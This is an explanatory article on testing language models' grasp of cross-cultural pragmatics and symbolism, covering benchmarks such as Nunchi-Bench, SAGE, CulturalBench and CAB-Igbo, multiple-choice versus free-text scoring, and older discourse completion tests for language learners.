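# Evaluation questions without a single right answer: testing whether language models understand cross-cultural pragmatics and symbolism

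## What are cross-cultural pragmatics and symbolism, and what does a test of them contain?

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how context, relationships and convention shape what an utterance means and does. Cross-cultural pragmatics deals with conversations between people with different conventions. Cultural symbolism covers the meanings a community attaches to things such as colours, animals and gestures. Researchers now write test questions about both for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people all over the world ask these systems what to say to each other.

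*Nunchi-Bench* (Kim and Lee, 2025), a set of questions about Korean superstitions, describes the kind of small misunderstanding such questions concern. A fan asks for an autograph, and the signer, who has only a red pen, starts to write the fan's name. The fan hesitates and then refuses, because a Korean superstition holds that writing a name in red ink brings death. The signer attached no meaning to the color, and neither person made a grammatical mistake or meant any harm.

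In cross-cultural testing, a cultural misalignment is a mismatch between the meanings or expectations that people bring to the same exchange. Writers on AI safety use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues the wrong goals.

### Meaning more than the words

People only imply much of what they communicate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she isn't going, although her sentence doesn't literally mean that. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature. Alan infers it from his question, the assumption that Barb is answering it, and the background knowledge that going to a party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same sentence would have implied something different. Barb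 could cancel the implication by adding that she might get away early. Differences in background knowledge are the main way such inferences go wrong across cultures, since a listener with different knowledge will draw a different conclusion from the same words.

People also use words to perform actions, called speech acts. A person who says "I resign" gives up a post by saying so. Apologies, promises, requests and refusals are speech acts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry credits the study of them with showing how much people do with language besides describing reality. In the autograph scene, the signer can tell that the fan has refused but has no idea why.

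EBSCO's *Politeness theory* explains politeness through "face", a person's self-image and social identity, which any interaction may threaten. In the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, positive face is the wish to be accepted by others, and negative face is the wish not to be imposed upon. According to the theory, people everywhere care about face but differ over what counts as polite. Mandarin speakers choose between a familiar "you", *nǐ*, and a respectful one, *nín*, which is usually for someone of higher status. But a course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University describes a student and her university advisor who generally called each other *nǐ*. A test-writer who accepted only the textbook rule would mark that pair as rude.

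In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas defined "pragmatic failure" as not understanding "what is meant by what is said", and divided it into two kinds. Pragmalinguistic failure comes from wording: native speakers systematically take a phrase differently from how the speaker meant it. Sociopragmatic failure comes from misjudging the situation, such as how close two people are, how much of an imposition a request is, or who has the right to make it. Suppose the fan declines the red autograph with "I'll think about it", which is a courteous no in his language, but the signer hears a maybe and waits. That failure is pragmalinguistic, and a good phrasebook would prevent it. If the signer instead understands the refusal but, out of friendly interest, presses for the reason in front of a queue of other fans, the failure is sociopragmatic. A language model that writes faultless, idiomatic sentences can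 still fail in this second way, and its fluency makes the failure harder to spot.

Thomas had in mind any two people of different linguistic or cultural backgrounds, not only learners talking to native speakers. In later research on language teaching, McConachy (2022) points to the "moral order", roughly the shared expectations by which people judge conduct, and to cultural schemas, the existing knowledge people use to produce and interpret a second language. The moral order helps to explain why people seldom experience a sociopragmatic mismatch as a misunderstanding, and instead see the other person as cold or pushy.

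### Why one symbol can mean opposite things

White is the usual colour of a wedding dress in much of Europe and North America, and a traditional colour of mourning in China. Nothing in the colour favours either use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a convention as a common practice that serves a social interest and perpetuates itself, and that is arbitrary in the sense that another practice could have done the same job. Symbols work in much the same way. Children learn what white means by attending their community's weddings or funerals, and adults from different communities can later have opposite feelings about the same white dress.

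The association may also apply only to one use of a thing. The Korean superstition is about writing names in red, so a Korean friend who avoids doing that may still love the colour. People in the same culture may also hold different versions of a belief. Kim and Lee mention a Korean superstition that eating chicken wings leads to infidelity, and Koreans disagree about whether it affects only women, only men, or others.

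*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, in Chinese and Spanish. It groups concepts by how closely they correspond across two cultures. Some concepts, mostly concrete ones, correspond fully. Others overlap in part. For example, the Chinese *guójiā* may match the Spanish *nación* or *Estado*, each with a different legal or symbolic emphasis. When one culture has no counterpart, Guo, Jiang and colleagues call this cultural vacancy, and they warn against simply translating the Chinese *yuán* as *destino*, "destiny". Their scenarios put such differences into ordinary situations, such as a session of children's fables in which the listeners disagree about whether a wolf, a fox or a butterfly is a good sign.

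### Knowing, framing and adapting

In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) argue that test designers use "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper, which makes it unclear which ability a score reflects. A person can have one of these abilities without another. For example, someone may know that many Koreans avoid writing names in red but mention it with a sneer, or be perfectly courteous but ignore every correction. To give each term a fixed meaning, the paper draws on three established models of how people learn to deal with other cultures. It keeps the parts that can be observed in language, drops those that concern human motives and feelings, and sorts what remains into three levels.

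Their running example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work.

Awareness is a matter of accurate information. The model should know the relevant forms of address, keep distinct groups apart and invent no customs.

Sensitivity depends on how the first reply frames that information. Japanese workplaces do value formality, but a model that presents this as a rule for every workplace is stereotyping, because it ignores differences of region, generation and organisation. Nejadgholi and colleagues also list ways a reply can mishandle cultural difference. It can deny that any exists, present one culture's way as more advanced, or insist that deep down all cultures want the same things, an error that is easy to miss because it sounds kind.

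Competence, in their sense, is the ability to adapt as the conversation goes on. If the user adds that the colleague is an old friend who dislikes ceremony, a competent model makes the draft less formal and keeps it that way in later messages.

This definition of competence is narrower than the everyday one. Nejadgholi and colleagues hold that only conversations of several turns, or studies with live users, can test it. A single question that asks for advice therefore falls between the levels, because a good answer takes more than recall but doesn't require the model to adapt. They still place *Nunchi-Bench* among the tests of competence, noting that its scenarios could be extended to several turns. They also say that the levels overlap in practice. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a test than for classifying tests. It is also limited by the three older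 models it draws on, which were developed around expatriates, students and workplaces. Those models describe an outsider coping with a foreign culture, while many users want help with relationships inside their own.

In their taxonomy, Nejadgholi and colleagues assume only that a language model's replies take recognisable stances, such as curious, dismissive or judging, not that the model has attitudes. This matters for grading because a grader can assess the stance of a reply without deciding whether the model has attitudes.

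*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) divides the subject differently, into cultural sensing, scoping and fluency. Its definition of cultural intelligence begins with detecting that an interaction is culturally sensitive. This is a useful addition because people who need cultural advice often do not know to ask for it.

### Cultures the model has not met

*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that training a model on facts about many cultures will never be enough. Cultures change, and they can always be divided further by region, age, religion and occupation, so a model will always encounter groups that its training data barely covers. A high score on a test about ten cultures is evidence about those ten and may not carry over to others.

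They make the case by extending a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to answer in place of one of the correspondents. In the new version, several pairs of friends share the cable, each with its own history and style, and the octopus learns to imitate them all. Then a new pair arrives. The octopus could turn the newcomers away, which is unfair to them. It could answer in the old patterns, but the newcomers would find their friend incoherent. Saha and colleagues compare this to models that make more things up about under-represented cultures. It could stop to learn at fixed intervals, but new people arrive at unpredictable times. The best option is to notice that the pattern has changed and learn the new one from a few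 examples while keeping the conversation going.

Meta-cultural competence is the ability to do this, and Saha and colleagues give it two components. "Variational awareness" means knowing roughly how much practices differ, even without knowing who does what. "Explication and negotiation" means explaining what one does and doesn't understand, and finding out what is missing from the other person.

They show how to measure variational awareness with the question of which side of the road people drive on. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left, so a model that does not know which country the user means should be unsure. Once the question names Kenya, the uncertainty should vanish. Entropy puts a number on this: it is zero when one answer is certain and, for two answers, reaches 1 when both are equally likely. Across all countries the driving question has an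 entropy of 0.92, and for any single country it is zero. If $\hat{H}(C)$ is the entropy of the model's answers when the question names no country, and $\hat{H}(c)$ the entropy when it names country $c$, the measure is the average drop over the set of countries $C$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[\hat{H}(C) - \hat{H}(c)\right]$$

A positive value means that the model becomes surer, on average, when the question names a country. Saha and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 25 everyday questions about China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Uncertainty fell, as it should, on 48% of the questions for India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. On average, naming the country made the model slightly less sure for every country except the United States. The countries ranked differently on accuracy, with the United States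 last at 36%, which suggests that the method measures something other than factual knowledge. But 25 questions and one small model are weak evidence, the results varied far more between questions than between countries, and Saha and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration. The method also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies with closed models may not provide.

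A larger gap is that the driving question has one correct answer per country, unlike the question of whether to press a reluctant guest to eat more. Explication and negotiation matter more in situations like that, and Saha and colleagues leave open how to measure them.

### The parts of an item

An item is one test question together with its scenario, any answer options and its scoring rule. In a simple item about the red-ink superstition, the stem, or question itself, is "What does writing your name in red ink symbolise in Korean culture?" The key, the answer that earns credit, is that it will bring death. The three distractors, options meant to attract people who do not know the superstition, are good luck, a mark of honour and a new beginning.

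This item tests only awareness. In another item by Kim and Lee, the user is preparing a birthday cake for a friend who really likes red, and asks whether red would be okay for writing her name. The stem no longer mentions superstition, and the friend's taste is a trap, a detail that invites a particular misreading. The item is also open-ended, meaning the model answers in its own words instead of choosing from options.

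Test designers decide whether to offer options or ask for free text, and whether to mark answers right or wrong or give degrees of credit. All four combinations exist, though people often assume that multiple-choice questions have a single right answer and that open-ended ones are graded subtly.

| | Right or wrong | Degrees of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The red-ink question with four options | Situational judgement tests that award points option by option |
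| Free text | A fill-in-the-blank quiz on superstitions | The birthday-cake question |

Kim and Lee gave the quiz in the lower left corner to 33 Koreans in their twenties to make sure that the superstitions in their test were common knowledge. Participants answered in their own words, and each answer was marked right or wrong. Kim and Lee kept the 31 of 35 topics on which more than half of the answers were correct. They score replies to the cake question from −1 to 2, with full marks for identifying the superstition and a penalty for getting it wrong. Linguists have also long collected free text from human speakers with discourse completion tasks, in which people supply a missing line of dialogue. Situational judgement tests, which employers use to screen applicants, instead offer a fixed list of responses and can give partial credit for the second-best.

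In the SAGE benchmark, Guo and colleagues advise against treating answers as simply correct or incorrect, and they label several types of option by risk, from a low-risk request to hear more about the other person's culture, through mild misunderstanding, to high-risk value judgements. These labels could be used to give partial credit, but for multiple-choice items they count only an exact match with the reference answer. A model that picks the mild misunderstanding therefore scores zero, the same as one that calls the other person's symbol outdated.

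## Why is choosing one right option not enough?

Exact-match scoring does little harm when everyone in a culture would give the same answer, as with the question of what red ink means in Korea. But if the question is what the signer should say after the fan refuses the autograph, the signer might apologise and borrow another pen, or ask what is wrong, and many Koreans might accept either. If the answer key credits only one of these replies, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the question.

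*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives an example from a commonsense test. Ash fails a test, retakes it and does well, and the options for how Ash will feel are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The marked answer is "accomplished", but people who rated the options found "proud" more plausible. In the research behind the example, people rated an option other than the marked answer most plausible more than a fifth of the time.

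Even when the answer key is sound, choosing an answer is a different skill from writing one. Balepur and colleagues note that models perform inconsistently across the two, so success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. They also estimate that only about 7% of ChatGPT requests ask it to evaluate or compare things, while nearly all ask for free text. For example, someone who asks what to say to a hesitant fan does not have four replies to choose from.

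Options can also give the answer away. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, collected 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions and had five local people check each one. A simple program that ignored the questions and chose the option statistically closest to the country's name scored 40% on the multiple-choice version, where guessing among the four options scores 25%. Chiu and colleagues therefore made a harder version, in which a model judges each option separately as true or false and earns credit only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested, fell from 89.6% to 61.4%. People scored 92.4% on both versions.

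Much of that fall could be due to arithmetic rather than to exposing guesswork. A model that judged each statement correctly 89.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right on only 64% of the questions ($0.896^4 \approx 0.64$). The results on questions with several correct answers are more telling. An example is which utensils Chinese people usually use, where a spoon may count as well as chopsticks. In the harder version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on questions with several, while the gap for people was only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that models choose the most typical answer and reject the others. A test that credits only one option per question would not detect this tendency and might reward it.

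### One question, two formats

To find out how much the options help, a researcher can ask the same question with and without them. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this with questions about Malaysia. In one version, models chose among ready-made combinations of statements, such as "I and III". In the other, they had to work out the combination themselves. The scores of 14 models fell by 17 to 43 points. The models still saw every statement in the second version, so it did not test free-text answers, although the paper calls it open-ended. Some of the drop also comes from lower odds of guessing correctly. With four statements, a random guess succeeds one time in four in the first version and one time in fifteen in the second.

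*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) removes the answer options. Its benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, kinship, funerals, proverbs and social customs. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Others ask why a family may bury a child without mourning rites, which requires knowledge of the belief in *ogbanje*, children who die and are reborn repeatedly. Native speakers reviewed every question, and the team revised or dropped any that the reviewers disagreed on.

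Each question is written in English and Igbo, and in two formats. The multiple-choice version has four options, and each wrong option reflects a particular misunderstanding, such as a Western reading of an Igbo custom. In the free-text version, the model is given only the question and has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

Uzor and colleagues tested eight models. For the free-text version, they used a sample of 59 questions and put each one in three ways: entirely in English, in Igbo with English instructions, and entirely in Igbo. A native-speaking linguist graded 1,415 answers on four qualities, each from 0 to 2, without knowing which model had written which answer.

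| Quality | What earns 2 points | GPT-4o mini, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic fidelity | Fully accurate and specific to Igbo culture | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Representational richness | Detailed and nuanced cultural content | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Linguistic quality | Fluent, grammatical language | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Full suitability to the context | 1.02 | 1.26 |

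On these 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its free-text answers were fully correct, scoring 2 for epistemic fidelity. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the eight models, reached 97.2% on multiple choice and 26.0% in free text. No other model got above 4.5% in free text.

The wrong answers are often well written. GPT-4o mini earned full marks for language on every answer, including those in Igbo. The gap between multiple-choice and free-text results also appears when everything is in English, so the Igbo language does not explain it. In English, seven of the eight models chose the correct option more than 96% of the time across the full benchmark, but the linguist judged only 4% of the free-text answers correct and classed 93% as mainly fabrication. Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching instead of genuine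 cultural reasoning.

### How much the gap proves

That conclusion depends heavily on one person's marks. Nobody else graded the answers, so we don't know how often another Igbo expert would have agreed. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a study with two graders.

The marking also seems to have been severe. The linguist had instructions to give the lower score when in doubt, and the published averages show that answers rarely got the middle score. A scale designed to give partial credit therefore worked almost as right-or-wrong marking. GPT-4o mini's 177 answers earned 11 points in total for epistemic fidelity, with four fully correct answers scoring 2, three scoring 1 and 170 scoring 0. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash imply 46 answers with a 2, two with a 1 and 129 with a 0. One would expect far more 1s, because the rubric gives a 1 to partly accurate or superficial answers,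 and "shallow description" was one of the linguist's most frequent error labels in English.

Two of the four qualities, epistemic fidelity and representational richness, received the same score on every answer, so the four weren't separate measurements either. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be rich, since its detail only elaborates a mistake. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why no answer was accurate and thin, which should happen often when answers are limited to two to four sentences.

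Pragmatic proficiency, the quality most relevant to cross-cultural pragmatics, was hardly more independent. For both models in the table, its average almost exactly equals the share of fully correct answers plus half the language score. This would happen if the linguist gave every fluent answer one point and added a second only when the facts were right. We can therefore learn little from the scores about whether a model can respond suitably when unsure of the facts, or badly despite knowing them.

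Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 96% on the multiple-choice half in English, which suggests that many of the wrong options were easy to reject. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources, first by extended family and then by nuclear family. A wrong option says that people must divide everything into equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A reader who knows nothing about the Igbo might well rule that out. Some of the gap may therefore come from weak wrong options, which could be rewritten. The free-text questions have flaws too. One asks which "of the following" criteria defines a good death but lists none.

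People, too, find it easier to recognise an answer than to explain it. Balepur and colleagues cite research showing that students do worse when they have to supply answers themselves. An Igbo speaker might recognise the meaning of the five-part kola nut but write an explanation that a strict linguist would mark down. Uzor and colleagues report no human scores in either format, so we can't tell from their study how much of the gap is specific to language models. The models they tested were also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models may well do much better in free text, since Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more than ten times as many fully correct explanations as GPT-4o mini. Their multiple-choice scores were only ten points apart.

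Paired tests on other subjects have found gaps of very different sizes between multiple choice and free text. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on the day's news in both formats. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70 to 71% without, and the models ranked in the same order either way. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built on real medical cases, neither format was consistently easier. Of 42 pairs of verdicts, ten had a pass only in free text and six had a pass only in multiple choice.

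*LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests comprehension of long recordings, comes closer to supporting Uzor and colleagues. It compares the free-text grades for questions that models had answered correctly in multiple choice with the grades for questions they had answered incorrectly. A question from the first group had the better free-text grade only 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection between multiple-choice and free-text results.

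Grading rules also affect the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of video tests, graded free-text answers against the text of the correct option. A system that described the right event in different words could lose credit, which made free text look harder than it was. The gap also grew as the study raised the pass mark. In CAB-Igbo, the pass mark hardly matters because so few answers received intermediate scores.

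Uzor and colleagues are still right that a high multiple-choice score is not evidence that a model can explain a custom. Even allowing for strict grading, 170 zeros out of 177 is a poor result. Their stronger claim, that the models were only matching patterns, doesn't follow, because recognising the right answer may reflect real but partial knowledge, as it does in people.

CAB-Igbo also doesn't test what happens when only one answer is accepted but several are defensible, because its guidelines instructed writers to avoid such questions, including those where regional customs differ. Its results show only what can happen when a test offers options.

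### Whether cultural tests have become trivia

A broader criticism is that most cultural tests cover the wrong things. Two position papers make this case, *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) and *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025). Both argue for a view without running an experiment. Oh and colleagues call the approach they criticize the "trivia-centered paradigm". Some of the argument's premises are much stronger than others.

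Zhou and colleagues start from the idea that people make culture by interacting, and don't just know it as a list of facts. They give the example of two Latina students from rival gangs. One addresses the other in Spanish, and the other retorts that her Spanish isn't good enough. They are fighting over who counts as properly Mexican, and by doing so they both confirm that Spanish matters to the answer. A quiz about Mexican-American customs would not test for this. Facts still matter, though, since there would have been nothing to sort out if the signer had known about red ink.

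The next premise is that the same behaviour means different things in different settings. Some Asian American teenagers put on a "foreign" accent to help their immigrant parents understand them, and use it mockingly with classmates. If a question omits the setting, the answer depends on which setting is assumed. The premise is hard to dispute, but the remedy is to describe the scenario more fully, which can be done with or without answer options.

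Zhou and colleagues then argue that the "facts" in many datasets are really stereotypes. Americans in the Midwest tend to call fizzy drinks "pop", and other Americans know this about them. Someone who gathers cultural facts from online discussions collects what people know about a group, its reputation, and misses whatever nobody thinks to mention. A reputation can also be out of date. People still describe Pittsburghers in terms of the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. This objection is most serious for datasets taken from the web. It applies less to CAB-Igbo, whose writers worked from community sources, though communities repeat stories about themselves too. Zhou and colleagues say they are not dismissing datasets that record reputations, since a reputation is itself part of the culture.

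Oh and colleagues add that cultures differ over what makes a reply good. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a grader used to English business emails might wrongly strike out as padding. A cheerful "Good question!" can be grammatical in Korean but still sound awkward, and a grader from outside the culture may not notice.

Accuracy scoring assumes one correct answer, so it penalises other answers that members of the culture would accept. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, reviewed prominent cultural benchmarks and named six that treat the majority's view as the truth. Suppose 60% of the people consulted would press a reluctant guest to eat more and 40% would not. An answer key based on the majority view would mark the 40% wrong about their own culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues regard such disagreement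 as a normal part of cultural life that a benchmark should record.

The last premise is that single questions don't test how a model interacts with a user. Oh and colleagues quote a Korean user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt a little offended when it suddenly switched to informal speech. The user could have felt this way even if everything in the reply was factually correct.

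These premises support different remedies. The objection to allowing a single correct answer is the most damaging, but it concerns how questions are scored, so it applies to open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones. Addressing the point about interaction would require longer conversations, which neither format in CAB-Igbo provides. None of the premises shows that factual questions are useless, and Oh and colleagues accept that cultural facts matter. They also warn that using an automated judge to score free-text answers doesn't remove the problem, because the judge's scores reflect cultural assumptions too.

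### What closed questions do well

Multiple choice became popular because it saves labour. Balepur and colleagues trace it to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914 as an efficient way to measure comprehension, and automatic scoring later spread it through schools. It saves just as much labour when testing language models. Uzor and colleagues had one linguist to grade answers, so they covered only a fifth of their questions and left out the personas, such as a professor or a married woman, that they asked models to adopt in the multiple-choice test. The same eight models produced 78,144 multiple-choice responses, which a computer could score by comparing letters. Another laboratory can repeat that scoring and get the same result.

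Fixed answer choices make it practical to test models in many languages. Hiring expert graders for free-text answers in as many languages as *Global PIQA* (2025) covers would be very difficult. For that test, more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked everyday questions in 141 language varieties. One part has 100 two-choice questions for each of 136 varieties. These were written directly in the language, and many are about local food or customs. Another part translates a common set of questions with little cultural content.

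The models in this test included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, all from 2026, and some averaged more than 90% on both parts. Comparable results for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find. Scores in some languages were much lower. On the locally written questions, the best score was 59% for Burushaski and 63% for Meitei Manipuri, where guessing would give 50%. In Lingala, the best model scored 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the locally written ones. This suggests that it lacks cultural knowledge rather than knowledge of the language, although the local questions vary in difficulty. Developers can use closed questions to find weaknesses like these cheaply, then pay for closer study of them.

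Closed questions prevent a grader from misjudging an answer, but the person who wrote the key can still make mistakes. In a final check of *Global PIQA*, contributors changed 7.3% of the locally written questions in the original language. The order of the options can also affect scores. In CAB-Igbo, four of the eight models did significantly worse after Uzor and colleagues shuffled the options. Such errors are at least easy to inspect, and once a key is corrected, every later test can use the corrected version.

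Closed questions may also be enough when the aim is to compare models. Suzgun and colleagues got the same ranking from both formats, and even in CAB-Igbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first in both. Closed questions also suit narrow practical requirements. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many developers need localisation, meaning adaptation to a particular use and audience, more than general cultural competence. For example, a simple check can show whether a shopping assistant has ordered food that breaks a customer's religious rules.

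For questions with more room for judgement, Balepur and colleagues propose a compromise from education research, in which the model chooses an option and then explains its choice. A computer can still score the choice, and a grader can give partial credit if the model supports an unexpected choice with a good reason. In the autograph scene, a model might pick the apology when the expected answer is to ask what is wrong, and explain that a question could embarrass the fan in front of the queue. The grader would still have to judge whether that reason is good.

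## What did tests of human speakers learn about questions with several acceptable answers?

Language teachers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a chatbot. They wanted to know whether learners with good English grammar could also apologise to a professor or turn down a friend, but there is no single correct apology. Their usual tool is the discourse completion task. In the written version, as Brown (2001) defines it in *Pragmatics tests*, students read a description of a situation and write what they would say in it.

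In a well-known item by the linguists Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain, a student called Miriam has forgotten to bring a teacher's book that she promised to return today. The test-taker writes Miriam's reply in a gap between two lines spoken by the teacher. In the first, the teacher says she hopes Miriam has the book. In the second, she accepts Miriam's reply and asks her to remember the book next week.

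Many replies would do. Miriam might apologise, explain what happened, or promise to bring the book another day. The teacher's next line, which testers call a rejoinder, rules out a few others. For example, if Miriam offers to run home for the book, the teacher's line about next week sounds odd. Rejoinders reduce the number of acceptable answers, but they also reveal how the other person will react, which a real speaker has to guess. Liu Jianda left rejoinders out of a test for Chinese university students, which he describes in *Assessing EFL learners' interlanguage pragmatic knowledge*.

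### Six formats for the same situations

In the early 1990s, Thom Hudson, Emily Detmer and J. D. Brown at the University of Hawaii designed six tests of how Japanese learners of English make requests, refuse them and apologise. Most later work builds on their report, *Developing prototypic measures of cross-cultural pragmatics* (Hudson, Detmer and Brown, 1995).

Three of the six tests are completion tasks, in which test-takers write a reply, choose one from a list, or hear the situation and record a spoken reply. The fourth is a role play, in which they act out the scene with an examiner. In the other two, test-takers rate themselves, either on how well they would handle a situation they have read or on how well they performed in the role play.

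The situations vary in three ways. Power is the extent to which one person can impose their will on the other, as an employer can with an employee. Social distance is how unfamiliar the two people are. Imposition is how much the speaker asks of the listener or inconveniences them, so borrowing a dictionary ranks low and asking for help moving house on a Saturday ranks high. Each factor has two levels, which gives eight combinations, and using each combination with three speech acts gives 24 situations.

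Two of the apology items show why this is useful. In one, you are collecting rent from a housemate and knock over a small, empty vase, which doesn't break. In the other, you are handing in a job application and knock over a vase, spilling water on the manager's papers. A quick "oops, sorry" suits the first accident but not the second. Power, distance and imposition all differ between the two, so a tester needs items with the combinations in between to find out which factor a learner has misjudged.

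In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Pragmatic Knowledge Using a Reciprocal Written Task Format*, Grabowski (2007) objects that the grid treats power and distance as fixed, although people can change them as they talk. It also leaves out sarcasm, deference and other signs of feeling, and tests only what learners say, not whether they understand what others imply.

Every reply gets a rating from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, except in the multiple-choice version. In the written, oral and role-play tests, trained raters do the rating and ignore grammatical mistakes. This scale allows for several acceptable answers, since two quite different apologies can both earn a 5.

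### How consistent the scores were

Reliability measures how much of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences rather than chance, from 0 (all chance) to 1 (no chance). *Evaluating Six Measures of EFL Learners' Pragmatic Competence* (Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain, 1999) gave all six tests to 25 first-year students at a university in Tokyo. Liu later wrote new tests in three of the formats, each with 12 request situations, and gave them to 89 students in China.

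| Format | Who scores it | Reliability, Japan | Reliability, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written completion | Raters | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Multiple-choice completion | Answer key | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Oral completion | Raters | 0.93 | not used |
| Role play | Raters | 0.86 | not used |
| Self-assessment | Test-taker | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Self-assessment of role play | Test-taker | 0.93 | not used |

In Japan, the written and multiple-choice tests worked less well than the other four formats, according to Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain. Students took those two tests at home, with only a signed pledge not to get help, which may partly explain the difference. Brown (2015), in *Testing intercultural pragmatics ability*, a short review of the field, is therefore too generous in saying that all six formats worked reasonably well.

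The reliability figure for written completion was low largely because the students' scores were so similar. Reliability depends on how much test-takers differ as well as on how much error there is. These students averaged 92 points out of 120, with a standard deviation of less than 7. The typical error in a student's score was 3.8 points, almost the same as in the role play. When people can write whatever they like and have a week to do it, most of them find an acceptable answer, so their scores do little to distinguish them.

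The raters also disagreed more about the written answers than about anything else. The combined reliability of three raters was 0.49 for written answers and 0.93 for role plays. A clerical error may explain some of the disagreement, because the published results include a total of 139.9 from one rater on a test with a maximum of 120. In China, Liu had two raters train with a manual and discuss a sample first, and their combined reliability was 0.90.

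The multiple-choice test was the least consistent of the six, even though it had no raters who could disagree. Its typical error was 9.6 points, or about two questions, so a student who scored 70 might easily have scored 60 or 80 on a similar test.

### Why multiple choice was hard to write

One of the multiple-choice items is set at a ski club meeting. The club president, sitting next to you, asks to borrow a pen, but you have only one and need it. In the first option, you apologise casually and offer to check whether John has a spare. In the second, you are "terribly sorry" and suggest the president might ask John. In the third, you say no, you can't lend it.

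According to the test's instructions, a native speaker would find only one option fully appropriate. The first is the most likely candidate, but the second is only a little stiff for the occasion, and a formal person might well say it. The third is blunt, though perhaps not between old friends. A rater could give these replies a 5, a 4 and a 2, but under the answer key one earns five points and the other two earn none.

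The main difficulty with multiple-choice tests is writing wrong options that native speakers will reject but learners might choose, because responses are seldom clearly polite or impolite. According to Brown, the Hawaii team found that their multiple-choice version did not work particularly well. Yamashita (1996), in *Six measures of JSL pragmatics*, adapted the tests for North Americans learning Japanese and found numerous problems with the same format. A later Korean version of the tests left out the multiple-choice section.

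Japan's national university entrance exam avoids the difficulty in a different way. Its English listening test, which nearly half a million people took in 2007, includes multiple-choice items that ask test-takers to complete a conversation. *Multiple-Choice Discourse Completion Tasks in Japanese English Language Assessment* (Setoguchi, 2008) shows that the wrong options either contradict the facts or come at the wrong point in the conversation, rather than being impolite. In one item, a man says he cycles to work, and a wrong reply mentions a motorcycle. In another, a man says he has started a really good book, and a wrong reply has the woman promise to lend it to him when she has finished. These options are clearly wrong, so the answer key is hard to dispute. But a test-taker can get every question right by following the conversation, without knowing what would be rude. That suits a listening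 exam, though Setoguchi found signs that pragmatic ability still affected how hard the questions were.

### Taking wrong options from real answers

Liu still used options that are wrong because of manners, but he did not invent them. He began by collecting situations. Thirty Chinese students each listed ten recent occasions when someone had made a request, and other students rated how likely some of these were to occur in their own lives. Fifteen Chinese students and ten native English speakers then judged the speakers' relative power, their familiarity with each other and the degree of imposition in 24 of the situations.

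Thirty-three Chinese students and eight native speakers then wrote what they would say in each situation, and two native speakers marked what was inappropriate in the students' answers and explained why. Liu chose four to eight replies for each situation and corrected any grammatical mistakes, so that nobody could reject an option for its English alone. Ten native speakers judged whether each reply was appropriate. The native speaker's reply that most of them accepted became the key, and the two student replies that most of them rejected became the distractors. Five other native speakers then took the test, and all five chose the key on every question.

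The result was far more consistent than the earlier test. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain had estimated reliability by comparing students' scores on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. A standard formula then converts the correlation $r$ between the two halves into an estimate for the whole test:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

Their multiple-choice figure of 0.56 implies that the two halves, of 12 questions each, correlated at only about 0.39. Liu's whole test had 12 questions and a reliability of 0.86, by a closely related measure. Using the learners' own situations probably helped, as did using their mistakes. Some of Yamashita's participants had complained that situations in the older tests did not fit their circumstances, but Liu's students reported no such problem.

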